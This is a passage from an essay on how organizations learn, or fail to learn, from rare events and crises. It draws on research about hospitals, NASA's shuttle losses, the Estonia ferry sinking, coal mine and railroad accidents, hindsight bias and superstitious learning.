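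He distinguished *resiliency* from *retention*. *Organizing for Resilience* (Sutcliffe and Vogus, 2003) summarizes resiliency as absorbing a jolt and restoring the earlier order. Retention meant that a hospital kept new practices after the strike. The difference matters for the audit idea because a very resilient hospital can return to normal after a strike without learning from it or changing anything it exposed.

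A hospital's strategy and ideology predicted its adaptation better than its formal structure or its spare resources did. Meyer used "ideology" to mean shared beliefs, along with the stories, language and ceremonies that sustain them. *How Ideologies Supplant Formal Structures And Shape Responses To Environments* (Meyer, 1982), a companion paper on nineteen hospitals, reports that hospitals with harmonious ideologies tended to have simple structures, while those with discordant ideologies tended to have elaborate ones. Meyer argued that ideologies guide the response to an outside threat by affecting both people and structures.

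This gives limited support to the view that money alone does not explain what happened in Baltimore. Nineteen cases are few for separating four possible causes, and reserves that a hospital already holds are not the same as $20 million from an insurer. Meyer also found that jolts gave administrators opportunities to introduce unrelated changes, which closely fits the museum's case. A reorganization that follows a crisis may therefore be one that managers had wanted for years.

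Meyer's framework also assumed that hospitals would try to return to a stable state, and he later found its limits. Meyer, Brooks and Goes chose 30 hospitals to follow over time for *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions* (1990). In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, other organizations bought three, and seven changed chief executives. The whole industry was changing, so there was no stable state to return to. The strike results apply best to a short shock in an otherwise stable environment.

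### Attention at Novo Nordisk

The Danish company Novo Nordisk, a leading producer of insulin, had a crisis in 1993 that began with a mock inspection. Staff wanted to see how the company would fare with the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, which had become stricter about manufacturing standards. The insulin was fine, but the company could not document every detail of how it made it. As Lee and colleagues recount, the company risked losing its license to sell insulin in the United States.

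In *Attentional Triangulation*, Rerup (2009) used qualitative data gathered over a long period to work out why the crisis surprised the company and what the company learned from it. He found that people at different levels of the hierarchy had paid attention to different things, and that the company had failed to attend coherently to weak signs of danger. He argued that learning from the crisis meant understanding why it had happened and then designing the organization to prevent another.

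His main concept, attentional triangulation, combines three qualities of attention. Attention is *stable* when people keep returning to an issue over time, *vivid* when they have a detailed picture of it, and *coherent* when people in different units and at different levels attend to it in compatible ways. Each can exist without the others. For example, a clerk might file the same compliance form every month for ten years, but if the form has only one box to tick, that attention is stable without being vivid. An engineer might understand a problem in detail while the board has never heard of it, in which case attention is vivid but not coherent.

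BP shows what can happen without coherence. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a pipeline leak in Alaska followed in 2006. Lee and colleagues write that BP improved safety after each accident, first in refining and then in its pipelines, but each lesson stayed in its own division. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11 people. Lee and colleagues blame a company culture that sacrificed safety for profit. The earlier accidents had exposed real weaknesses and led to changes, but no single division could have repaired that culture.

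The Novo Nordisk case also complicates the idea that it takes a rare event to expose what ordinary checks miss, because there a check exposed the problem. The check was unusual in that someone ran it to the regulator's standard instead of the company's own.

### The view from the middle

Beck and Plowman (2009) argue in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* that middle managers can combine the differing views Rerup found across levels of the hierarchy. These managers sit two or three levels below the chief executive, so they hear the strategic view from above, the technical view from below, and rumors from one another. Senior managers who interpret an event alone tend to see what fits their plans. Front-line managers have blind spots too, because they tend to compare a new problem with their latest technical one.

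Beck and Plowman's model follows an event through four stages. In *anticipation*, people hear rumors and notice the ones that fit what they already believe. In *confirmation*, they explain the event by comparing it with the past cases that come most easily to mind. In *culmination*, they revise those explanations as they respond, and in *aftermath*, they judge what the event meant. Beck and Plowman propose that middle managers should bring conflicting rumors and explanations into the open during the first two stages. In the last two, managers should blend these into a shared account, because people who are acting together need to agree on roughly what they are dealing with.

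They illustrate the model with the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. On the second day of the flight, video suggested that a piece of foam might have hit the wing during launch. A working group asked for more pictures of the area. Some groups at NASA classed the strike as outside normal experience, while others considered it an accepted risk. Senior managers ignored or denied the requests for pictures, largely because they remembered earlier foam strikes that had done no serious damage. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth.

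The example supports only part of the argument. People near the middle of NASA noticed the problem and asked for pictures, but they lacked the power to get them. Encouraging middle managers to speak up helps little if someone above them can refuse without giving a reason, and Beck and Plowman acknowledge that differences in power may block the process they recommend. They also offer no case in which middle managers played this role and the organization learned more as a result, so their four propositions remain untested. The stages may also not suit sudden events, such as a roof collapse, because these leave no time for anticipation.

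The museum may have avoided the problem by being small. Fay could walk up to Wilson and ask for the insurance job, and Williams's idea for a repair shop had to go up only one level. An organization that small has less need for a middle layer to carry information between the top and the bottom.

### Would the museum have changed anyway?

Because the museum survived, its story is hard to use as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 museums lose their roofs. Half improvise well and half badly, but survival depends entirely on good insurance, which 40 percent of each group have. Then 20 good improvisers and 20 bad ones survive. A researcher who visits one of the surviving good improvisers will see teamwork followed by recovery and may easily conclude that the teamwork caused the recovery, although in this example it made no difference. The evidence against that conclusion comes from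 the 30 museums that improvised just as well but closed.

If the B&O museum had failed, it would probably have exposed the same flaws in its roof and gaps in its insurance policy, or worse ones. Johnson might still have shut off the gas, and the housekeepers might still have searched the debris. But without a year of insurance cover for salaries, the staff could have been out of work within weeks, and the museum would have lost the abilities they had shown. Few researchers would have come to study what happened. Sutcliffe and Vogus make a related complaint that their field often uses "resilience" as a leftover label for organizations that unexpectedly survive, so the word only restates the outcome.

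New money explains much of what changed after the collapse. The insurers paid about $20 million toward rebuilding, four times the museum's endowment, and by May 2005 the museum had raised another $8 million. Money had shaped the museum before, and its own *Museum History* says that its ups and downs mirrored the railroad's until 1990. If a donor had given the same sum in 2002, the museum might have built many of the same exhibits without any collapse. But the decision to build a repair shop is hard to explain by money alone, because without the collapse there would have been no crushed locomotives to repair.

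The director, rather than the storm, could explain the rest. No change of leadership coincided with the storm in 2003, but Wilson had already been transforming the museum for about three years. The fair would have been his big step, but the storm cancelled it, so nobody can know whether it would have drawn crowds and changed the museum's character by itself or failed.

The staff told their story after it had ended well. Wilson gave a talk titled "Tragedy to triumph" at the University of Michigan in October 2005, and the interviews that Augustine quotes date from October 2006, more than three and a half years after the collapse. The study also drew on documents, including the museum's annual reports for 2002 and 2003, which are less likely to be colored by the outcome. The collapse clearly exposed the insurance gaps and very probably led to the repair shop, but it is much less clear that it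 changed the museum's identity, which Wilson was already trying to change.

### Weaknesses that the stress creates

One complication with Meyer's comparison to an earth tremor is that a tremor can crack a sound wall as well as reveal a flaw in a weak one. At the museum, the falling roof broke the sprinkler main, and the flooding damaged the turntable. An inspector who saw the turntable the next day would have found a serious fault that did not exist before the roof fell.

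The same can happen to people and procedures. Hepfer and Lawrence (2022) note in a review of research on adversity that it impairs an organization's structures and performance. One way this happens is *threat rigidity*, a concept from a 1981 paper by Staw, Sandelands and Dutton. Under threat, decision makers seek less varied information and consider fewer responses, and control tends to shift to fewer people. Investigators may later find that two departments had stopped talking to each other and conclude that communication had always been poor, when it may have been good until the week of the crisis.

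Records from before the event are the best way to tell whether a weakness already existed or the stress created it. The policy's $5 million limit, for example, was already in writing. Checking again after the pressure eases also helps, because a fault that the stress created should fade as people recover, unless the event did lasting damage. Another way is to compare organizations under the same stress, as Meyer did. If all nineteen hospitals had failed in the same way, the strike would be a better explanation than anything peculiar to one of them.

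An organization may be prone to threat rigidity, a tendency to close up under pressure, long before it meets a threat. Sutcliffe and Vogus argue that rigidity is not inevitable and that organizations differ in how well they resist it. If so, the tendency is itself a latent weakness. An inspection on a calm day would not find it, but a realistic drill might.

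## What a single event can prove, and who decides what it proved

The ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic Sea on September 28, 1994, killing more than 800 people. Its bow visor, the hinged steel nose that lifts so that vehicles can drive aboard, had broken off. Marine Link recounts that the locks on a nearly identical visor had failed earlier on another ferry, *Diana II*, letting in seawater. *Diana II* was heading into calmer water and got major repairs in port. A different company ran the *Estonia*, whose crew knew nothing about the incident.

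People who wanted to learn from the *Estonia* had only one sinking to study. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz described two strategies for organizations with so little experience to learn from. One is to experience the event more richly, and the other is to simulate experience the organization never had.

### Getting more from one event

Experiencing an event richly means treating it as a story with many parts. A table of ferry losses lists a sinking as a single entry, but a minute-by-minute account can also show how the bow visor's locks gave way, what the officers on the bridge could see, when someone raised the alarm and how quickly passengers could get out. A shipping line can learn about its alarms from such an account even if it never has another visor fail. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends this approach to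 commercial aviation, where accidents are now so rare that airlines relying on them for lessons would seldom learn anything.

Several people can also interpret the same story, since a naval architect and a rescue coordinator will notice different things in it. March and colleagues thought experience could even change what an organization wants. For example, managers who had always put punctuality first might no longer do so after a frightening crossing.

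Simulated experience begins with near misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ferries of one type have made 20,000 crossings in rough weather without a loss. An estimate based only on losses would put the risk at zero. But if the visor locks failed on four of those crossings, and engineers believe that one such failure in ten would sink the ship, the estimated risk is 4/20,000 × 1/10, or one loss in 50,000 crossings. This estimate is weak because nobody has observed the one-in-ten rate. If the true rate is one in a hundred, the risk is ten times lower.

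The *Diana II* incident could have supported either figure. An engineer might have cited it as evidence that the locks were dangerously weak, and a manager as evidence that a good crew and repair yard could cope when the locks broke. Most near misses can be read both ways, because something dangerous happened but the worst outcome was avoided.

Investigators can go further by writing a hypothetical history, in which they change one step and work out what would have followed. If someone had warned every ship with a similar visor, the *Estonia*'s crew might have inspected the locks, slowed down in the storm, or decided that their own ship was sounder. The exercise helps identify which steps mattered. But each imagined step adds another guess, and people can choose guesses that suit them.

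### Agreement and correctness

March and colleagues saw a tension between getting people to agree on what happened and getting it right. In *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a study of what followed the *Estonia* disaster, Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) define the two standards. *Validity* is the extent to which people can use what they have learned to understand, predict and control events. *Reliability* is the extent to which their understanding is public, stable and shared. A reliable lesson in this sense is one that people agree on and continue to agree on, whether or not it is true.

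A lesson can meet one standard and fail the other. Before the loss of *Columbia*, senior managers at NASA shared a settled view that foam strikes did no serious damage. The view was reliable in the sense that they agreed on it, but it was wrong. Michelson's warning before Three Mile Island was right, but few people knew of it and fewer acted on it.

Organizations need some agreement about what went wrong, because people who disagree will have trouble coordinating a response. But an official report, a training course or a slogan can spread a mistaken lesson as efficiently as a sound one. March and colleagues said their own methods could not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival.

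### Why people may learn little, or the wrong thing

William Starbuck, an organization researcher, was more doubtful. In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009), he argued that all learning has uncertain consequences but that learning from rare events is especially problematic. People who examine an unusual event see many peculiarities and outside influences. Each is a reason to think the event has little to teach anyone else, which discourages learning across an organization. For example, the captain of another ferry could point out that the *Estonia* had a different visor, a different crew and a worse storm.

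Uncertainty makes matters worse. Starbuck lists several common reactions to it, including wishful thinking, biased estimates of probability, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to audiences. A chief executive who doesn't know why an accident happened still has to say something to regulators, staff and reporters, and may settle on whatever those audiences most want to hear. Prior beliefs matter most in Starbuck's account, since people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. At Districat, for example, the human resources department had a survey showing that one store was in trouble but read it as a sign of good management.

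Some of the reactions on Starbuck's list are sensible. Searching for more data and acting cautiously are reasonable when people don't know what happened, and someone with good grounds for a belief shouldn't abandon it after one surprise. Starbuck also concluded that individuals and organizations can benefit significantly if they actively try to learn. The objection is mainly to the idea that a crisis teaches people by itself.

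A crisis may also teach organizations something false. In *superstitious learning*, people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. The idea goes back to an experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. The birds began repeating whatever they had been doing when the food arrived, such as walking in circles.

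Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, studied American banks that bought other banks. Acquisitions are rare and complicated, and it is hard to judge afterwards whether one went well because the acquired bank becomes part of the buyer. Managers may then judge their skill by the number of deals they have done.

Zollo's earlier working paper, *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005), describes the method in detail. In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions and had not been bought, 51 replied. The main analysis used 29 of the 51, which had made 167 acquisitions between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated each deal on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured actual performance by comparing the buyer's stock returns over the three years after the deal with those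 of companies of similar size and valuation.

The managers' ratings were almost unrelated to the stock returns, with a correlation of 0.063. And the larger the share of its past deals that a bank considered successful, the worse its next deal tended to do. Part of this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zollo also found that the pattern was stronger at banks that had done more deals. If experience had been correcting the managers' judgment, the pattern should have been weaker at those banks.

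Banks that wrote down what they knew did better. Zollo counted tools such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. The harmful effect of past success disappeared at banks whose count was one standard deviation above the mean. Varied experience also helped. Writing a manual may help because it forces managers to spell out what they think causes what, but the result may also reflect that well-run banks write more manuals.

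The evidence suggests overconfidence, but it has two weaknesses. A bank's stock price over three years reflects much besides one acquisition, so the managers may have known things about their deals that the returns didn't show. They also gave all their ratings in 1996, after most of the results were in, so the study has no record of how confident they felt before each deal. These banks had made about six acquisitions each, which is much more practice than most organizations get with crises. A company that has survived its only crisis has even less basis for judging whether it responded well or was lucky.

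### Knowing how it ended

People who investigate a disaster already know the outcome, which leaves them open to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments published in 1975. In one, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were first told that one of these had happened, and they rated it as more likely than people who weren't told did, even when it was false. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the passage they considered relevant, which is worrying because investigators have to pick out the relevant facts.

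More recent experiments find that hindsight bias is real but varies. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people rated the actual outcome about 61 percent likely when judging in hindsight and 50 percent likely when judging as if they didn't know it. Those who began in hindsight lowered their estimates by about ten points when asked to ignore what they knew of the outcome, so clear instructions may remove much of the bias.

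*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people rated outcomes as *less* foreseeable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted toward what happened. This is another reason to prefer records from before the event.

### What a missed warning is worth

Suppose investigators want to know whether an organization's *escalation* route is broken, meaning that warnings don't reach people with the authority or expertise to act on them. Before investigating an accident, they put the probability at 30 percent. They then find a warning that nobody acted on. How much should this change their estimate?

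It depends on how often they would find such a warning if the route were sound. Say that a search turns up a missed warning in 80 percent of cases with a broken route and 20 percent of cases with a sound one. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the probability that the route is broken:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63 percent

The missed warning has roughly doubled the probability, because it is four times as common with a broken route as with a sound one.

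But the investigators know how the story ended. They read thousands of messages looking for anything that resembles the accident, and an offhand remark that nobody would have noticed the week before now looks like a warning. Suppose that they would find one in 90 percent of cases with a broken route and 70 percent of cases with a sound one:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36 percent

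The same warning now raises the probability by only about six points. The search finds 90 percent of real failures instead of 80, but its findings are much weaker evidence because it finds something almost everywhere. Finding no missed warning would be more informative, since it would lower the probability from 30 percent to about 13.

In practice nobody knows these percentages, but investigators can roughly estimate them by searching an uneventful month as thoroughly as they searched the month of the accident. If they find just as many ignored messages, the messages don't explain why the accident happened when it did. They may also be a poor sign that anything is broken.

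A latent weakness is present in quiet months too, so ignored warnings in March, the quiet month, could mean either that the search counts too many messages as warnings or that the route has been broken since at least March. One way to tell is to mix messages from the two months, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask people who don't know about the accident to mark the ones that deserved a manager's attention. Someone can then check whether the marked messages reached the right person. If they mark 40 from March and 36 reached that person, the route was mostly working. If only 10 did, it was already broken.

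This comparison would have helped in judging how badly Babcock & Wilcox handled warnings before Three Mile Island. Kelley's neglected memo looks damning by itself, but one would want to know what happened to the company's other memos of similar importance.

### The dispute over the *Estonia*

The investigators discussed so far want the right answer, though they may fail to find it. But after a disaster, many of the people involved have something to lose from particular answers. A design fault in the *Estonia*'s visor would count against the shipyard and poor maintenance would count against the ship's operators, but a bomb would count against neither.

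The headlines that Rerup and Zbaracki cite, most of them from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, show roughly how the argument went. Within a week of the sinking, the newspaper reported that the visor had broken away. By March 1995 Meyer Werft, the German yard that had built the ferry, was hitting back at critics. One of the official investigators resigned in July 1996. In June 1997 a report blamed maintenance, and two days later the newspaper reported that someone had attacked a claim about the ship. That September, a theory about a bomb prompted a new legal bid by victims' families. The joint commission of Estonia, Finland and Sweden blamed the bow door in its final report that December, and Meyer Werft rejected the findings at once. A group of German experts published a rival report in 1999.

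The argument continued in 2004, when Swedish television reported that the ferry had carried smuggled military equipment, and in 2020, when a documentary again cast doubt on the official finding.

Rerup and Zbaracki followed four parties through this history and found that they sometimes gained knowledge that was both valid and reliable, but more often gained knowledge that was only partly valid or partly reliable. Politics affected both what the parties learned and how widely they agreed on it. Earlier accounts of learning from rare events had assumed that everyone wants the truth and comes to share it once it is found.

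Rerup and Zbaracki don't regard the result as second-rate, because different parties pay attention to different aspects of an event and conflict can bring out things that one inquiry would miss. For example, a shipyard accused of bad design has a strong reason to examine how the owner maintained the locks. They conclude that conflict is essential to effective learning, but one sinking isn't enough to show this. They would need to compare disputed disasters with similar undisputed ones. Some conflict also distresses survivors and bereaved families while producing very little knowledge.

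Still, the ferry industry didn't need to agree on the cause before it changed. By November 1996, more than a year before the commission's final report, several countries in northern Europe had agreed to the Stockholm agreement, which required ferries to remain stable with water on the car deck. Water there is dangerous whether it gets in through a lock that was badly designed, worn or blown up. When an inquiry will take years, it makes sense to start with a lesson that holds under most of the competing explanations. The agreement might have addressed the wrong problem if the water had first entered somewhere else, as one critic suggested in letters to Lloyd's List.

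Such contests are common after crises. *Conclusions: the politics of crisis exploitation* (2008), the final chapter of a book of case studies, describes them taking place in the media, official investigations, parliaments and courts. Government leaders normally have an advantage there, but it does not guarantee that they win. The disputes may also continue long after the events. Bovens and 't Hart, in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, give the example of *The Sleepwalkers*, a history of how the First World War began. A century after the events, critics in Serbia accused its author of anti-Serbian bias.

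### Reports that show something was done

An organization can also avoid the argument by publishing a report that commits nobody to doing much. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that "lessons learned" reports are often written mainly to prove that someone in authority has "done something", and that they generally don't address the disaster's real causes or solutions. Birkland called them "fantasy documents", adapting the sociologist Lee Clarke's name for emergency plans that nobody could carry out.

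Birkland thinks these reports survive because it is hard to test whether anyone learned from an extreme event. After a hurricane, a city may publish a plan for better evacuations, but the next comparable hurricane could be thirty years away. By then most people will have forgotten the plan, and Birkland says most such reports are ignored as soon as they come out.

In an essay for The Society Pages, Birkland sets out five routes that can follow a disaster. Only the fifth is learning in the full sense, in which a thorough investigation finds the underlying conditions and leads to a change in policy. The fourth has a promising investigation, but its recommendations get lost in ordinary bureaucratic delay. The other three, which Birkland calls unfortunately quite common, don't really include considered action based on an informative investigation, and the reports they produce are the fantasy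 documents.

People sometimes distort what an event showed because they like simple explanations or want to protect powerful people. A version of Birkland's argument published by Scholars Strategy Network gives the example of people who blamed the Hurricane Katrina disaster on the "poor decisions" of impoverished residents to live in parts of New Orleans below sea level. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006), a study of emergency responders, found that the same problems persisted from one disaster to the next despite formal processes for learning from them.

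The argument is weak where it depends on motives. Officials who want to look busy may commission an accurate report, and sincere investigators may write one that everyone ignores. Readers can judge a report more reliably by what it commits people to do. "Improve communication between departments" is too vague to check, but if a report says "From June 1, the night supervisor may halt a test without approval," an outsider can check in July whether that has happened. Birkland believes that real learning is possible even in the rush after a disaster, if the people who set up investigations plan for the usual pitfalls.

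### Independence, access and publication

*Independence* means that investigators don't stand to gain or lose from what they find. Even a suspicion that they do can be damaging. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a panel that reviewed the US Air Force's safety investigation boards in the 1990s. The panel found that most impressions of the process were positive, but that too many service members believed outside factors occasionally drove the results. A significant portion of these doubters had firsthand experience of the boards.

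Independent investigators are still prone to hindsight bias, however. An outsider who knows about the explosion will read the old emails with it in mind, just as an insider would, and may know less about which complaints were routine.

This is partly a problem of access. Investigators need to see records and speak to people without the organization choosing which ones. They also need records from ordinary months. If a company hands over only the messages related to an accident, even an honest investigator can't tell whether the company ignored one warning in forty or thirty in forty. Outsiders often have to negotiate what they may see, as METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has had to do with OpenAI. The main evidence about the *Estonia* lay on the seabed, and in 2000 one would-be investigator planned to dive to the wreck in defiance of the Swedish government.

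When an inquiry publishes its evidence, people who weren't involved can check its reasoning. Readers can question the Cerro Grande Board's conclusions today because the Board published its chronology, including the two conflicting accounts of the 3 a.m. phone call. If it had released only a page of conclusions, readers would have had to decide whether to trust it. OpenAI published only a summary of the outside review of its 2023 board crisis, so readers are in roughly that position. Publishing everything can make witnesses more guarded, but an inquiry can withhold names and still publish its evidence.

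None of this guarantees that people will accept the result. According to Splash247's *Are the lessons being learnt from shipping's serious accidents?*, survivors and bereaved families after several disasters at sea have not been convinced that investigators ruled out other causes. Lloyd's List's *Estonia was a casualty of 'organisational culture' failings* reports a similar complaint from SAYFR, a Norwegian safety consultancy. SAYFR believes conspiracy theories about the ferry persisted for 26 years because the official inquiry settled on its conclusions too early.

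It is still possible to know what happened. In December 2025, according to The World's *30 years after one of Europe's worst maritime disasters, alternative theories persist* (2025), a Swedish, Estonian and Finnish team found that a structural failure had sunk the ship. The finding is consistent with the commission's 1997 explanation, and it came after critics had had decades to produce a better one. Some people will presumably keep doubting it, but their doubt is not evidence that a bomb sank the ship.

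People can agree on what happened and still disagree about why it happened or who was to blame. It was reported within days that the visor had come off, and this was hardly disputed afterwards. The reason it came off took much longer to settle. Who should have prevented it depends partly on what shipyards and owners owe their passengers, which diving cannot answer. In the Cerro Grande case, the error in the web form is beyond dispute, but the content of Powell's phone call is still open to dispute. Even people who agree on both can differ over how much to blame him.

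## Whether rare events change organizations more than routine experience, and for how long

To tell whether organizations in general learn more from disasters than from ordinary work, researchers need records of many organizations over many years, rather than an account of a single fire or sinking. They have found such records for coal mines, rocket launches and railroads. Serious accidents generally seem to change organizations more than minor ones do, but much of the change can wear off within a few years.

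### Coal mines

In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen estimated how a US coal mine's chance of a fatal accident varied with earlier accidents, both its own and those at other mines. He used accident records from 1983 to 2006, covering 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents.

BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon* reports that after a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85 percent lower for two years. The chance then rose, returning to its original level after about five years. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent, and for only a year.

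These are effects per accident, though, and minor accidents are much more common. If each of ten minor accidents in a hypothetical mine's year cut the remaining risk by 7 percent, together they would cut it by 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent. A fatal accident at another mine had an even smaller effect, 2.5 to 3 percent, but the industry had about 39 of those a year. If their effects compounded in the same way, a year's worth would cut the risk by more than 60 percent. The actual reductions are probably smaller, because the tenth accident in a year is unlikely to reduce risk as much as the first. Madsen estimated that any given mine has a fatal accident only once every 250 years, so most mines have to learn from small accidents and from other mines' large ones.

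Madsen could not tell from his data why the mines became safer. He thought deaths remind people how dangerous the work is, so they focus more on the safety procedures they already have. If he is right, an accident can make a mine safer without anyone discovering a gap in its procedures, which the audit idea would not lead us to expect.

### Rocket launches

Madsen and Vinit Desai compared learning from failure with learning from success in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They analyzed more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a failed launch changed with an organization's earlier successes and failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those with no failures on record. Madsen and Desai found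 little significant learning from success, though they did not rule it out in other settings.

They also estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held steady, organizations would lose half of what a failure taught them in about six years and half of what a success taught them in about eight months. Lessons faded faster in the coal mines, where the whole benefit of learning from a fatal accident was gone in about five years.

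The study is more relevant to failure than to rarity. About one launch in eleven failed, so many of these organizations had plenty of direct experience with failure.

Organizations also learned little from near misses. In 2002, insulating foam came off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After foam destroyed *Columbia* the next year, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. Engineers could have learned a good deal about foam from the *Atlantis* launch, but only the loss of *Columbia* alarmed people enough to investigate.

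### Railroads

Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied the Class 1 railroads, the largest freight carriers in the United States, from 1975 to 2001. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), they examined how a railroad's accident costs per mile operated varied with its own experience and with that of other railroads. When a railroad's accident rate differed from its *aspiration level*, roughly the rate it regarded as satisfactory, it benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from that of other railroads.

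This suggests that managers refine what they already do in a normal year and look outside for ideas in an abnormal one. They may therefore learn different things from unusual experience than from routine experience. But "unusual" here refers to a railroad's overall accident rate, and a single rare accident may not have the same effect.

In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) studied the same industry and years again and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. They distinguished four ways of learning: analyzing one's own accidents, imitating another railroad's response to an accident, adopting recommendations from outside investigators, and following new regulations. Railroads learned from others largely through the recommendations and regulations.

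This may be consistent with the mining study, in which a mine's own fatal accident had about thirty times the effect of one at another mine. That figure is per accident, and far more accidents happened elsewhere, so mines may also have learned more in total from others' accidents than from their own.

Outside recommendations help only if someone acts on them. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) reported that the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, had 102 open recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, some dating back to 1998. A spokesman said the agency was acting or planning to act on more than 70 percent of them and generally considered the rest infeasible or already covered by existing regulations. According to the version of the analysis in Carrier Management (2026), regulators had failed to implement most recommendations from accident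 investigations. However, the reporters concentrated on reforms that investigators had recommended repeatedly, which would tend to be the ones regulators had not adopted.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

One obstacle is regression to the mean, which also complicated the study of bank acquisitions. If 1,000 mines never learned anything and each had a 1-in-250 chance of a fatal accident every year, about four would have one this year, and most likely none of those four would have one next year. Someone who compared the two years would conclude that the four mines had become much safer, although their risk never changed. Their later record should instead be compared with their usual risk. Luck alone cannot easily explain Madsen's pattern, because it would return a mine to its usual risk, not keep it 85 percent lower for two years.

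Repeat accidents are also scarce. If each of Madsen's 938 fatal accidents had been followed by two years at the average risk, researchers would expect only about 7.5 repeat accidents. An 85 percent reduction would leave about one. The real numbers were probably higher, since mines with more workers tend to have more fatal accidents, but a few more or fewer accidents could still change the estimate considerably.

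Rare events also often bring new regulation. Madsen found that a fatal accident's effect on safety at other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because tighter rules required those mines to become safer.

Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2014 to compare each US underground mine with itself over time. They allowed for changes affecting all mines and checked whether accidents had already been falling before a death. After a death at a mine, government inspections there were 23 percent above average in the second year. Less severe accidents fell by 14 percent, but severe ones did not change significantly.

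This is hard to reconcile with Madsen's 85 percent. The two studies cover different periods, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues looked only at underground mines. Severe accidents are also rare enough that their method could have missed a real improvement. Their estimates were not very stable, either. *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014), apparently an earlier version of the work, found no change in accident rates after a death at a mine.

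Gowrisankaran and colleagues found much larger effects from disasters, defined as accidents that killed at least five people. In the second year after a disaster, the fatality rate at other mines in the same state was 83 percent lower, and the rate of less severe accidents was 17 percent lower. Productivity fell by 11 percent. Inspections at these mines had not increased, so they can't explain the drop in accidents. The researchers argue that a disaster makes any later accident more costly for a company, for example because the public and the courts will be less forgiving. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 percent, which suggests that companies were paying for closer supervision.

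The 83 percent figure comes from only five mines that had disasters, and all the mines in a state share the same disaster. The uncertainty estimate treated mines in the same state as independent, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

The last obstacle is statistical. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* found a flaw in the common method of predicting the next failure from running counts of past successes and failures. If a company's first three launches succeed and its fourth fails, its count of past successes before each launch is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the failure comes at the highest count. The count of past failures then rises by one and a new run begins, which also ends in a failure. Among launches with the same number of past failures, a higher count of successes will therefore always seem to predict failure. If the company's overall record isn't getting worse, the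 estimated effect of past failures has to offset this, so past failures appear to make another failure less likely.

The same thing happens with random numbers. In simulations with a 1 percent failure rate and no learning, the method found a statistically significant effect about half the time, when it should have done so 5 percent of the time. When the method was applied to deaths after liver transplants in American hospitals, the apparent learning effect was about half as large as in randomly generated data. A sounder test was based only on whether the previous patient at the same center had died within a day. If so, the next patient was about 0.7 percentage points *more* likely to die that quickly, compared with a usual risk of about 1 percent.

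The paper lists the launch and railroad studies among those that used similar models. It does not show that either is wrong, since their other variables and adjustments may reduce the problem. The launch study is more likely to be affected, because it compares exactly these two counts. The flaw is less likely to explain the mining result, because in its simplest form it makes past failures seem to give permanent protection, and the mines' improvement wore off.

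### How lessons fade

The shuttle losses gave Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler the idea that organizations alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they argue that a serious error shifts a company's focus to safety. In their account, the company returns to its other goals as the memory fades, which makes another error more likely.

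The study covered 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. Forty-eight had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or adding a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), these companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. These changes faded within the eight years of the study.

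The measures are indirect. A regulator may demand more trials after an error. The extra testing would then reflect compliance as much as a change of priorities, and it would naturally stop when the trials ended. Polidoro also said that no data point in the sample showed a company excelling at both safety and its other goals. That may be true of drug companies, but nuclear plants became both safer and more productive over the same decades.

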